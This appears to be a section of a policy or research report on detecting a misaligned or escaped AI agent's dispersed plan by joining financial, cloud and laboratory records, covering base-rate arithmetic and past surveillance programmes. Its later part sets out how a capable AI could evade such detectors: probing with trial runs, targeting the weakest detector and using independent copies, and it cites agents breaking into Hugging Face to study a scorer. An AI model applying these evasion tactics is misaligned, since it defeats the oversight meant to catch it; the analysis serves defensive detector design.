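The bank, the cloud company and the laboratory in the earlier example each see a fragment of the agent's plan. The company running the model may see all of it, because the agent has to decide what to buy, whom to hire and what to do next. If the agent does so through one provider that keeps faithful transcripts and examines them, nobody has to join data from different holders to detect the plan. Several of the other clues can also be found in a single holder's records, at least in favourable cases.

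| What an investigator wants to find | Who might find it alone | When it takes more than one holder |
|---|---|---|
| An agent planning something its users did not request | The AI company, or the organisation using the agent | The agent spreads its reasoning over several providers |
| An order that is dangerous in itself | The supplier or laboratory | The danger comes from a combination of orders at different suppliers |
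| One customer behind several accounts | A bank that handles all the payments | The payments come from different banks |
| An escaped agent's copies on rented machines | The cloud company, if the activity is conspicuous | The copies look like ordinary customers, and only the developer can recognise them |
| A link between rented computing and a later laboratory order | Nobody, though a bank may see both payments | The cloud company and the laboratory must say what the payments bought |

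Most of these joins are small. Two AI companies could compare suspicious accounts, or a developer could send a cloud company technical details of a missing agent. Linking computing records to laboratory orders requires a larger search if the investigator has no suspect, because it has to cover many customers who used both services for ordinary reasons.

That broader search is more tempting when an agent runs on private hardware. There may be no transcript outside the agent's own machine, and telecommunications companies would see no stream of requests to a model provider's known addresses. Investigators would have to rely on payments, orders, deliveries and messages to contractors. Joining records could help most in this case, but these are also the records in which an agent looks most like any other customer.

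## Can a rare plan be picked out of everyone's records?

An investigator without a suspect has to search the records of innocent people and companies, which vastly outnumber real plans. The share of real plans among everything screened is called the base rate. When it is very low, even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people, firms or transactions, which are called false positives. Joining data from several domains can greatly reduce the number of false positives, but only if innocent people who look suspicious in one domain are no more likely than others to look suspicious in the next, and often they are.

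### One detector and 300 million customers

Suppose a government screens 300 million people and companies, 10 of which have a plan. A detector run on bank records flags 90% of the plans and 0.9% of the innocent. It therefore flags 9 plans and 2.7 million innocent people and companies. An investigator who picked a flagged name at random would have about a 1 in 300,000 chance of finding a plan.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains this result. In its odds form, the rule is:

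*odds of a plan after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a flag is if there is a plan than if there is none. Here it is 90% divided by 0.9%, or 100. The odds before the flag are 10 to 300 million, or 1 to 30 million. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of 1 to 300,000. The customer is therefore almost certainly innocent, even though the flag is strong evidence by most standards.

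### Requiring flags in three domains

Now suppose that cloud companies and laboratories have equally good detectors, and that investigators look only at customers flagged in all three domains. If a flag in one domain doesn't change an innocent customer's chance of being flagged in another, the errors are independent and the likelihood ratios multiply. The combined ratio is 100 × 100 × 100, or one million, which raises the odds to 1 to 30. The list now contains about 7 real plans and 219 innocent customers, few enough for a small team to check. The best argument for data fusion is that it can produce a usable list from three signals that are useless separately.

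The result depends on how investigators combine the flags:

| Rule for investigating a customer | Real plans found, of 10 | Innocent customers flagged | Innocent customers per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag in the bank's records | 9 | 2.7 million | 300,000 |
| A flag in any of the three domains | 10 | 8 million | 800,000 |
| Flags in at least two domains | 9.7 | 72,500 | 7,500 |
| Flags in all three, independent errors | 7.3 | 219 | 30 |
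| Flags in all three, correlated errors | 7.3 | 21,900 | 3,000 |

The last row assumes that innocent flags tend to occur together. A biotechnology start-up, for example, might trigger all three detectors because it is new. Suppose an innocent customer with one flag has a 9% chance of each further flag, instead of 0.9%. The joint false rate is then 100 times higher, and false alarms rise from 219 to about 21,900. The correlation need not be very strong, since 91% of innocent customers flagged in one domain would still pass the next check.

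The 90% detection rate is also generous, because each step of a dispersed plan looks ordinary on its own. If each detector caught only half the plans, the three-flag rule would find about one of the 10 and still list 219 innocent customers. The base rate is also a guess, since nobody knows the real number for misaligned AI. With 90% detection and independent errors, most flagged customers would be guilty if there were 1,000 real plans. If there were only one, the rule would have roughly a one-in-four chance of missing it.

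Investigators could compare the three lists of flagged customers without pooling everyone's records, but they would still have to recognise the same customer on each list. The National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008), an appendix to a report on counterterrorism and privacy, describes how often this matching fails. Names have several spellings, people move house, and identity numbers are missing or wrong. A missed match would hide a plan by leaving its three flags under different names, and a false match could combine several innocent people's flags into one apparent suspect.

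### The sceptics' case

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argue that using predictive data mining to search for terrorists would waste investigators' time and endanger civil liberties. The method uses statistical patterns to find people worth investigating when there is no particular suspect. Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They accept that the method works for marketing and for detecting credit-card fraud, where companies can learn from many thousands of past cases. But terrorism, they point out, produces only one or two major incidents every few years, and each is planned differently. A serious plan by a misaligned AI would be even harder to detect this way, since there are no confirmed examples to learn from.

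Without known patterns to search for, an agency could look for anything unusual. Jonas and Harper object that everybody is unusual in some respect, while a terrorist could escape notice by behaving as normally as possible. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, noted that the more characteristics an analyst considers together, the more likely an innocent person's combination of them is to be rare. Someone's travel, phone calls and purchases may each be normal, although very few people share all three. Joining data therefore reduces false alarms if investigators require several specific warning signs at once, but can increase them if they treat any rare combination as a warning.

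*Conclusions and Recommendations* (2008), the main text of the same National Research Council report, judged automated terrorist identification "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The Council expected the false leads to exhaust any reasonable investigative capacity. It considered success against credit-card fraud a poor guide to counterterrorism, because a bank can usually clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer, can tolerate a few missed frauds, and soon learns which suspicions were right. Counterterrorism agencies rarely have any of these advantages.

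Jonas and Harper support their case with a story from Robert O'Harrow's book *No Place to Hide*. After the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched American records for people with traits he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. He produced a list of 1,200 names, five of them hijackers. Jonas and Harper call this a false positive rate of over 99%, meaning the share of people on the list who were innocent. The 0.9% false positive rate in the worked example is instead the share of innocent people who are flagged.

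Asher's list was very good, given how rare hijackers were. About one person in 16 million in the population was a hijacker, compared with one in 240 on the list, and a police force could realistically check all 1,200 people on it. But Asher chose his criteria after the attacks, when he knew who the hijackers were and how they had operated. Jonas and Harper also make this objection, which is much stronger than their complaint about the percentage. The list shows that a filter can be narrow enough to be practical, but not that anyone could have designed this one in August 2001.

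### Screening in stages

Defenders of data mining reply that the familiar calculations assume a single test of everybody. In *Information Awareness*, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) simulated a system that makes two passes and uses the links between people. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency responsible for Total Information Awareness, partly funded their work.

The simulation had 1,000 groups of five people, and each group had a 2% chance of being plotters. The first pass gave everyone an imperfect suspicion score, which tended to be higher for plotters. The simulation then linked each person to others, with half the links staying inside the group. The second pass averaged each person's score with the scores of everyone linked to them. An innocent person with a high score by chance usually had low-scoring associates, so the average fell, while a plotter with a low score tended to have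 high-scoring associates, who raised the average. In the main test, the second pass did better than the first at every threshold for suspicion.

They also tested a version that collected links only for the 2% of people with the highest initial scores and for those directly connected to them. It was less accurate but needed complete records for only about 10% of the population.

The simulation shows that the simple arithmetic can be too pessimistic, but about one person in 50 in the simulation was a plotter, far more than there would be in reality. The worked example assumed one in 30 million. A better ranking would help at either base rate, but the rarer the plotters, the more innocent people would rank above them.

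Jensen and colleagues also concede that their method is almost no help in detecting people who act alone, and that its assumption of independent errors is "almost certainly false for many specific cases". Both limitations matter for detecting an AI's plan. The agent that hires a contractor and orders laboratory services is linked mainly to innocent businesses, so averaging its score with theirs would make it look safer. The method would have more useful links to analyze if several copies of the agent opened accounts and paid one another.

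In *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009), Ted Senator gives numbers for a longer sequence of screening steps. He assumes that there are 3,000 plotters among 300 million people, and that investigators can identify a high-risk 5% of the population whose members are ten times as likely to be plotters. Two independent tests, 99% and 99.9% accurate, then screen that group. Only about 150 innocent people would be flagged by both tests. But at least half the plotters would be outside the high-risk group, and investigators would have to find them by following links from those they caught.

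With 10 plans instead of 3,000, the high-risk group might contain five of them, and the search would still produce about 150 false alarms. Investigators could manage a list of that length if they had a good way to choose the group and the two tests made independent errors. For AI plans, nobody has established which group is high-risk. "Customers that use AI agents" would be a poor choice if ordinary companies use them too.

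Senator defends data mining, but he agrees with Jonas and Harper that predictive mining is unlikely to be useful as the first step in mass screening. He thinks patterns work better on existing police and intelligence records, because people in those databases are already more likely to be dangerous. He adds that commercial transactions are often neither useful nor appropriate. This damages the case for a system that would begin with everybody's purchases.

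Piatetsky-Shapiro (2002) argues in *Can Total Information Awareness work* that suspicious patterns will stand out from the noise given enough history and repetition. Repeated observation would help against a group that prepares for years, but an AI's plan might be over in a fortnight. A company with an unusual but lawful business will also look unusual every month, so twelve monthly flags may be hardly more informative than one.

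### Starting from a suspect or from a hypothesis

Jonas and Harper do want agencies to join data about people they already suspect. They point out that Nawaf al-Hazmi was in the San Diego telephone directory, and that several other hijackers shared addresses, a payment card or a frequent-flyer number. Federal authorities already suspected Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, so an investigator could have started with them and followed these links without knowing what a typical terrorist buys.

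A search that starts from a known plotter is much easier because the investigator begins with far better odds. Suppose that one in 100 people who share a payment card with the plotter is an accomplice. By Bayes' rule, a single flag with a likelihood ratio of 100 then makes it about as likely as not that the flagged person is involved. The same flag on a random member of the public leaves the odds of involvement at 1 to 300,000.

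*The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale's 2007 testimony to a US Senate committee, replies that Jonas and Harper draw too sharp a line between the two kinds of search. He argues that anyone who shares a frequent-flyer number with a suspected terrorist deserves investigation, but that an agency may have to screen all frequent-flyer accounts to find such people. He is right that a suspect-led search can pass through many innocent people's records. Even so, investigators check each record for something specific and need not look further at the people who don't match.

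An investigation of an AI's plan could start from an account that an AI company reports or the address of a server that an escaped agent used. Small details like these connected the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigations. But if every step looks ordinary and nobody reports anything, investigators have no suspect to start from, and this is when advocates of fusion most want to search for patterns.

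Analysts can sometimes search for a pattern without past examples of it. The National Research Council accepted that they might work out what an attack would involve, especially if the attackers had few options, and then search for those activities. In one of its examples, which closely resembles a dispersed plan, several people who are in contact each buy an unremarkable amount of a chemical, but the total would be enough to do considerable harm. The council expected the vast majority of such networks to be innocent.

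Taipale suggests two further ways around the shortage of examples. Terrorist attacks are rare, but activities that may precede them, such as identity theft and setting up front businesses, are common enough for a detector to learn from. An agency could train a detector for each activity and combine them. It could also ask a "red team" of experts to plan an attack as a terrorist would, then search for the traces that plan would leave. Senator describes a system for finding improper market trading. The system's patterns came partly from hypotheses about possible schemes, and its developers tested and revised the patterns before using them.

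These replies answer the claim that a search is impossible without past cases, but it is still very hard to find out whether a hypothesised pattern works. The National Research Council observed that an agency can estimate its false alarms by investigating a sample of the people it flags. To estimate how many plans it misses, it would have to find some of them by other means. In the worked example, officials could measure the 0.9%, but the 90% would be an educated guess. Secrecy makes independent checks even harder, as Harper told the Senate committee when it asked whether existing programmes worked (*The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, 2007).

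The National Research Council proposed a way to test whether additional data helps. Researchers could hide invented plotters in a synthetic population, run a detector on all the databases, and then remove the databases one at a time to measure how much the detector's performance drops. The same test could show whether adding communications records to bank and laboratory records finds more AI plans or only exposes more people.

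AI developers could also generate more realistic examples than counterterrorism researchers could, by giving agents harmless stand-in goals in a simulated economy and recording what they buy and whom they hire. But the council warned that synthetic data cannot validate a detector for real-world use. A detector might learn the habits of the simulated agents and miss a real agent that behaved differently.

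### What AI changes

Language models most clearly change the time needed to review false alarms. A person who spent half an hour on each of the bank detector's 2.7 million false alarms would need about 750 working years. A language model could read all the files much sooner and pass on only those that still looked suspicious. It could read messages and contracts as well as tables of payments. The National Research Council noted in 2008 that most data about terrorists was in free text, video or audio recordings.

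Much of this work needs no examples of past plans. The council listed several such tasks, including detecting aliases, gathering all the records about one person and grouping related events. Better matching of names and accounts would also reduce the linking errors that weaken any joined system. Hugging Face did this general kind of work when it used a language model to correlate its security signals, as did OpenAI when it searched its own logs. Both companies could check a suspicion against detailed records of activity on their own systems, whereas a bank that flagged a payment would know little about what the customer did next.

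Cutting the cost of reading alerts does not in itself make an alert more likely to be real. Suppose an AI reviewer correctly clears 99% of the innocent customers on the bank's list and keeps 90% of the real plans. About 27,000 innocent customers and 8 plans would remain. The list would be about 99% shorter, but it would still contain more than 3,000 innocent customers for each plan.

Even that performance is possible only if the records contain something that distinguishes a plan from ordinary business. If a start-up and a misaligned AI leave identical records of payments, rentals and orders, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a more intelligent reader cannot raise it. The reviewer would need to get new evidence, perhaps by asking the company what its order was for. AI could make such enquiries cheap enough to send to thousands of customers, though another AI might answer them.

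AI could also make errors less independent. If the bank, the cloud company and the laboratory all use the same language model, and it misjudges an innocent customer in one domain, it may misjudge them in the other two as well. Telling each reviewer about earlier flags would make this worse, because a reviewer who expects to find something suspicious is more likely to find it. Using different models and keeping each one's results from the others would help, but innocent causes that affect all three domains, such as starting a company, would remain.

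A high score in a test of alert triage can therefore be misleading. A model could give the right answer for 99% of cases in a test where half the cases are real. If it made both kinds of error equally often, its likelihood ratio would be 99, almost the same as that of the bank detector that flagged 2.7 million innocent customers. To judge such a model for population screening, an agency would need to know separately how many real cases the model misses and how many innocent ones it flags, and whether those errors coincide with the errors of the detector that raised the alert. Fraud and cybersecurity teams can measure much of this because they have many confirmed cases, but their results may not apply to a kind of plan that nobody has yet confirmed.

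People would still have to decide what to do about the customers who remained on the list. The National Research Council warned that staff, especially inexperienced ones, may accept a computer's conclusion because doing so feels safe. Even in the best case, where errors in the three domains are independent, an official who treated every flagged customer as guilty would be wrong about 97% of the time.

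## What did earlier mass data programmes find?

After the September 11 attacks, several governments searched large collections of records for terrorists they had not yet identified. Those searches are the best available evidence of how a search for AI plans might turn out. The searches found very little, although politicians cancelled some programmes before anyone properly tested them. Two programmes that began with known suspects did much better.

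### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness is the closest precedent for joining everybody's records. DARPA set it up in 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan. Poindexter argued that terrorists have to make transactions to prepare an attack, and that these leave a recognisable signature. The argument for searching for an AI's plan is almost the same.

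The programme drew on several research projects. Genisys was meant to let analysts search very different databases together, with or without merging them. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery was meant to identify people, payments and meetings in text and records and work out how they were connected. Analysts would then look for partial matches to patterns of possible attacks. According to accounts of its intended scope, the programme was to cover card purchases, bank deposits, phone records, travel bookings and medical records.

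DARPA also paid for privacy research. Its researchers planned software that would sit between the analyst and the data, hide people's identities until someone authorised their release, and log every search. For some records, especially medical ones, analysts would have needed a court order to learn a person's name.

Nobody found out whether DARPA's Total Information Awareness programme worked. In May 2003 DARPA told Congress that its tools were still in preliminary testing, that its work on patterns in transactions used only synthetic data, and that a full prototype would not be ready until 2007. It renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, which did little to calm the public, and Congress cut off its funding that September. The known costs include a $19 million contract for a prototype.

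Congress ended the public programme, but some of the work, including search tools, continued elsewhere. A classified annex to the 2004 defence budget funded this work, on condition that agencies used the tools only for military or foreign intelligence purposes against people who were not US citizens. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that the prototype and a project on collaboration between analysts and software had moved to a research office linked to the National Security Agency (NSA), under the new names "Basketball" and "Topsail". According to later press accounts, the research on privacy safeguards did not survive the move.

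Two smaller American programmes also ended early. The Multistate Anti-Terrorism Information Exchange, or MATRIX, combined states' driving-licence, vehicle and criminal records with commercial data from Seisint, Hank Asher's company. In an early demonstration, Seisint scored people on how likely they were to be terrorists and gave the authorities 120,000 high-scoring names. The company claimed that arrests followed, but this does not show how many of those people were terrorists. Officials said they had removed the scoring from the version police used. States withdrew over privacy and cost, and MATRIX closed in April 2005 when about $12 million of federal funding ran out.

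The Department of Homeland Security spent about $42 million on ADVISE, a tool for finding links and patterns in very large datasets. In 2007 the department's own reviewers found that pilot projects had used real personal data without the required privacy assessments. The department cancelled ADVISE that year and said commercial products could do similar work more cheaply.

### Germany's search for sleeper agents

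Unlike DARPA, the German police carried out a search on a national scale. Three of the September 11 pilots had been students in Hamburg, and the police wanted to find other "sleepers", meaning terrorists who live inconspicuously until they receive orders. They used *Rasterfahndung*, or grid search, which compares databases to find everyone who fits a profile.

State police forces obtained records from universities, residents' registration offices and the national register of foreigners. They looked for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from certain mainly Muslim countries. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, about 5.2 million records produced 11,004 matches. Across the country, the police screened about 8.3 million people and put roughly 32,000 in a national file. Federal police compared this file with other lists, such as holders of pilot's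 licences, to decide whom to investigate further.

The Federal Constitutional Court later noted that, as far as anyone could tell, the search had not exposed any sleepers or led to a terrorism charge.

Germany may have had no more sleepers to find. If so, the police searched thoroughly and got the right answer, but they couldn't have known that. The profile was also poor. It flagged only about 0.4% of the people screened, less than half the rate assumed in the worked example, but most of those flagged were ordinary Muslim students. The search added little evidence about what any of them had done.

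A Moroccan student challenged the search in North Rhine-Westphalia, and the court ruled in his favour in April 2006. It held that police may use the method only when specific facts point to a concrete danger to something as important as a person's life or the security of the state. A general threat, such as the one that had existed since September 11, was not enough. Under that test, German police could not search the whole population's records just because a misaligned AI might exist. A report that a particular agent had escaped and was buying dangerous supplies would give them a much better case.

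### The NSA's telephone records

From late 2001 the NSA collected records of most Americans' telephone calls, including the numbers, times and durations but not the content. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) describes how analysts used these records. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that a telephone number was connected to terrorism. Analysts could then search five years of records for that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts one step further out. If everyone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single starting number would lead to a million people at the third step.

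Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. Intelligence agencies responded with a list of 54 counterterrorism cases in which either the programme or a separate one for foreign communications had "contributed to a success story". Only 12 involved the telephone records. The Board, an independent government agency with access to classified material, examined all 12 and sorted them by what the records had contributed, counting some in more than one category.

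| Contribution of the telephone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no contacts in the United States | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 (arguable) |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
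| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The one suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him years earlier and had already linked his phone number to open investigations. The Board thought the FBI might well have found him without the programme. In 2020 the appeals court that reviewed his conviction said the classified record did not support the impression officials had given of the programme's role.

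Two of the Board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed its recommendation to end the programme. They gave more weight to what the records might contribute in a future emergency. This is reasonable, since a few years without an emergency do not show that a safeguard is useless. But the Board had also found that in nearly every case, investigators could have got the same information by requesting particular records from telephone companies.

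Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Under the system that replaced it, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA could obtain records within two steps of an approved number. The agency still received about 434 million call records from 11 targets in 2018. In a 2020 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the new system had led to 15 intelligence reports, two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led to an investigation, and the FBI dropped the other lead after checking it. The system cost about $100 million over four years.

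The Board partly blamed changes in technology since the first version of the programme. The NSA also had to delete its records in 2018, because telephone companies had sent it data it had no authority to hold. It stopped using the system in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

### Fusion centres

Fusion centres are state and local offices where American police and federal officials share information about terrorism and other crime. In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a two-year study of them. The study found that the Department of Homeland Security could not work out how much it had spent on the centres. Its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

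The subcommittee's staff examined 610 draft intelligence reports that the centres produced over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. Department reviewers had cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or might have violated the law. Of the 386 unclassified reports that the department published, 94 had some connection to terrorism. Some of those repeated news stories or information that the FBI already had, and many came out months late. The staff found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot.

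The department objected that the study was out of date and ignored the help that local police received from the centres. Both criticisms are fair if the study is treated as a verdict on fusion centres, which still operate. The study is also weak evidence about data fusion, because the centres mostly relied on officials reporting things that seemed suspicious rather than on searching joined databases for a pattern. It is better evidence of what happens when a government rewards offices for the number of warnings they send.

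### Programmes that reviewers credit with results

The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program provides some of the strongest evidence for large data collections. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury began obtaining records of international payments from SWIFT, a company that carries messages between banks. A 2010 agreement with the European Union covers the data stored in Europe. It prohibits data mining and requires every search to start from existing evidence connecting the subject to terrorism.

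The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the three years to November 2021. European authorities made 508 requests to the US Treasury, which found nothing for 202 of them and returned 47,845 leads for the rest. The Treasury also sent Europeans another 10,884 leads on its own initiative. Investigators used the data after a terrorist attack in Vienna and to trace people who had paid for foreign fighters' journeys to Syria. The reviewers called the programme "a key and efficient instrument".

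These figures warrant some caution. A lead is information to follow up, so tens of thousands of leads could yield few arrests and no averted attacks. The Treasury, which runs the programme, supplied many of the examples of its value. The Commission had negotiated the agreement it was reviewing, so it was a less independent judge than the American oversight board.

The same board credited another programme with results. Section 702, an American surveillance law, lets the NSA collect the communications of chosen foreigners abroad, including the content of emails and calls. In a second 2014 report, quoted in Dissent's *PCLOB report on the surveillance program operated pursuant to section 702* (2014), the Board called the information "valuable and effective in protecting the nation's security". It counted about 30 cases in which the collection had first revealed unknown terrorists or plots. According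 to the Congressional Research Service's *NSA Surveillance Leaks*, officials defending the NSA did not always distinguish this programme from the telephone records programme, and some critics accepted the value of one while doubting the other.

In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States asked him how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver and was plotting to bomb the New York subway, and put him under constant surveillance. He abandoned the attack after learning that the authorities were watching him. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the bulk telephone records contributed only a previously unknown phone number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

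Whether a search started from a suspect does not fully explain why some searches worked and others failed. Analysts of the telephone records also had to start from a suspicious number, and the Treasury's database contains the payments of many innocent people. The type of information mattered too. A call record shows that two numbers were in contact, and the FBI could usually get that record from a telephone company. An international payment message can name the parties and their banks in several countries, which would take much longer to piece together by other means. Zazi's email revealed what he intended to do.

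### DARPA's second attempt

In 2016 DARPA returned to the idea of finding plots in transactions when it announced Modeling Adversarial Activity, a programme to detect attempts to obtain weapons of mass destruction. DARPA noted that investigators normally used transaction data to check leads from other sources, and it wanted to know whether merged data could produce the leads.

The method represents each dataset as a network, where the points are people, companies or places and the links are payments, shipments, messages or journeys. Software first merges the networks by matching points that represent the same person or company. An analyst then writes a template of the activities that a weapons plot would require, and the software searches the merged network for matches. A template for a dispersed AI plan might link a new company to rented computing, a laboratory order and a hired contractor.

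Because there are so few real plots to learn from, DARPA also paid for synthetic data. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory generated large artificial networks and hid adversaries' activities in them. Mathematicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested their search methods on such networks and on real ones, including transport links and activity on Twitter. The real networks showed how well the software handled ordinary data but contained no known weapons plots.

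These tests showed that software can find a planted pattern when given a template for it, but some templates matched the network in an enormous number of ways. The published work does not report finding a real weapons plot. Writing the right template for an AI plan would probably be even harder, since the AI might reach its goal by a route nobody had imagined.

### How far the record applies to AI plans

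None of these programmes tested the search that advocates now propose, which would join bank, cloud and laboratory records. Total Information Awareness never reached a full trial, and DARPA's later programme relied largely on synthetic plots. The German police had records of people's personal details, and the NSA had records of phone calls. Nobody has publicly tested the proposed search, so the past failures do not prove that it would fail.

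The best reason to think a new attempt might do better is that current AI could remove some of the obstacles that held earlier programmes back. Language models can now read free text, which was a research problem for DARPA in 2002, and they could have thrown out many of the fusion centres' worst reports within minutes.

Other programmes failed mainly because of the data they used, not the speed or skill of the analysis. An AI could have reviewed all 32,000 German files in a day, but it could not have identified terrorists from age, religion and university enrolment. Nor could it have made the telephone records more useful to the FBI, which already had the same information. A new system would need records that reveal something investigators cannot get more simply. Laboratory orders might qualify, and so might the transcripts of AI agents, which, like Zazi's email, can reveal a purpose.

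The successes may not fully carry over to AI either. Targeted surveillance worked against terrorists because they contacted people whom intelligence agencies were already watching. A misaligned AI might have no such contacts, so investigators would need a different lead, such as a warning from the company that developed it.

Secret successes could also be missing from this history. They are unlikely to change the conclusion about the telephone records, because the Board saw classified evidence and the intelligence agencies had a strong reason to show it their best cases. Much less is known about Basketball and Topsail, and one of them, or some later programme, may have found a plot through a pattern alone. A government that wanted to justify a new system with such a success could let a similar board examine the case and publish its conclusion, as the NSA did with its 12 cases.

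## Would a capable AI adapt to a detector it knows about?

A capable AI could change its behavior once it learns what a detector looks for, as fare dodgers and spammers do when they learn what gets them caught. In the example of 300 million customers and 10 plans, each detector was assumed to catch 90% of the plans regardless of what the AI knew about the detector. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so an AI with something to hide might well study whatever could expose it.

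No published study appears to have tested whether an AI would adapt a dispersed plan to a detector it knows about. The evidence comes from airport screening, mathematical models of cheating and inspection, and experiments with decoys on computer networks. It suggests that adaptation would badly weaken a system that requires several warning signs at once, but would do less damage to random checks and to signs that are hard to remove.

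### Airport profiles and trial flights

From 1999, American airports used the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which compared passengers with a secret profile and picked some for extra checks. In *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a university course, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that a patient group of attackers would have a better chance against CAPS than against purely random searches. Although the profile was secret, passengers could tell when they had been picked. A group could therefore send members on harmless trial flights and choose an attacker from those the system had not picked.

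Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that an airport can thoroughly search 8% of passengers. A thorough search finds a weapon 75% of the time, and the ordinary check for everyone else finds it 25% of the time. If the airport picks all 8% at random, it catches an attacker 29% of the time (0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25%). Suppose it instead uses the profile to pick 6% and picks only 2% at random. An attacker who never fits the profile then has only a 2% chance of a thorough search, and the airport catches him 26% of the time. Chakrabarti and Strauss put the difference at four percentage points, but their figures give three.

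The difference is small, and the 75% and 25% are guesses. But the profile was supposed to make the airport safer, and against this group it makes it less safe. The paper also reports simulations of 7,000 attacks for each of several profiles and numbers of trial flights. Once an attacker had made four trial flights without being flagged, CAPS did worse than random searches. After six, the profile was useless. More accurate profiles made little difference, because the group needed only one member whom the system missed.

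Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, reply that a trial can also deter an attacker. In their example, the system has a 60% chance of picking a lone terrorist for a thorough search. That search would stop him 85% of the time, and the ordinary check would stop him 20% of the time. He will attack only if he thinks he has at least a 25% chance of success. Without a trial flight, his overall chance is 41%, so he goes ahead. If he makes a trial flight and the system picks him, he learns that his chance is only 15% and gives up. The trial flight therefore lowers his overall chance of attacking and succeeding to 32%.

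They also doubt that a group has unlimited members whom the system rates independently, since intelligence services may know that the members are connected. Whether the ratings are independent matters a great deal for an AI that can run copies of itself. If the terrorist in the example has one accomplice, and the system rates the two independently, there is a 64% chance that it overlooks at least one of them, which raises the chance of a successful attack from 32% to 51%. If the system always gives both the same rating, the chance of success stays at 32%.

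### The price of looking ordinary

Trial flights show how an opponent might learn what a detector responds to. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, studies how people then spend effort or money to change whatever a classifier measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who know this can fill the attic with unread books.

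Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which Jury publishes a rule and Contestant decides whether to change. Contestant changes only if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of changing, so Jury can plan for the change. Suppose a school wants families with at least 50 books, and any family would buy up to 40 more to get a place. If the school asks for 50 books, families with only 10 will get in. If it asks for 90, only families that already had at least 50 will get in, as the school wanted, but those with fewer than 90 will have to buy books just to qualify. A stricter detector of AI plans could similarly force honest start-ups to spend money on looking less like a plan.

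The approach works best when some signs are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to his malicious website defeats the message's purpose. Their classifier took into account how much each change would hurt a spammer. It beat a standard classifier even when they had estimated that harm badly and spammers did only a little gaming. The study used real reviews but modelled the spammers' reactions.

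The equivalent of the link in an AI's plan is whatever the plan cannot do without. An AI can easily rewrite the reason it gives for a laboratory order, but it may have no substitute for the laboratory or the computing it runs on.

A detector can also use a sign that is easy to fake, if somebody checks it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a loan applicant who can earn a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or lie about his assets. Lying costs 0.2, plus another 2 if the lender detects it. If the lender detects 5% of lies, lying costs 0.3 on average and the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, lying costs 1.0 on average and he earns the credential.

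In this model, each additional lie brings another chance of discovery. If someone tells three lies, each with a 40% chance of exposure, there is a 78% chance that at least one will be exposed. This is a good argument for watching several domains, because an AI would have to keep up a convincing story with the bank, the cloud company and the laboratory at the same time. Whether the argument works depends on what investigators do when only one of the three stories is exposed.

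### The three domains after adaptation

Suppose adaptation cuts each detector's success rate from 90% to 30% but leaves its false alarm rate unchanged. The 30% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the effect.

| Rule for investigating a customer | Plans found, of 10: no adaptation | Adaptation to the bank only | Adaptation to all three | Innocent customers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flag in the bank's records | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 million |
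| A flag in any domain | 10 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 8 million |
| Flags in at least two domains | 9.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 72,500 |
| Flags in all three domains | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 219 |

The figures for innocent cases assume that the detectors' errors are independent. After full adaptation, a single-domain rule still finds three plans, while the rule that needs all three flags finds about 0.3, because the chance that all three detectors flag a plan is 30% × 30% × 30%, or 2.7%. Under the three-flag rule, a plan escapes if any one detector misses it, so an AI can concentrate on the detector that is easiest to evade. Adapting to the bank's detector alone cuts the number of plans found from 7.3 to 2.4.

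This is a serious problem for data fusion, because the best argument for it was that requiring three flags produces a short list. The list is still short after the AI adapts, but it contains about 810 innocent customers for every plan, up from 30. The rules that adaptation weakens less produce lists too long for anyone to investigate.

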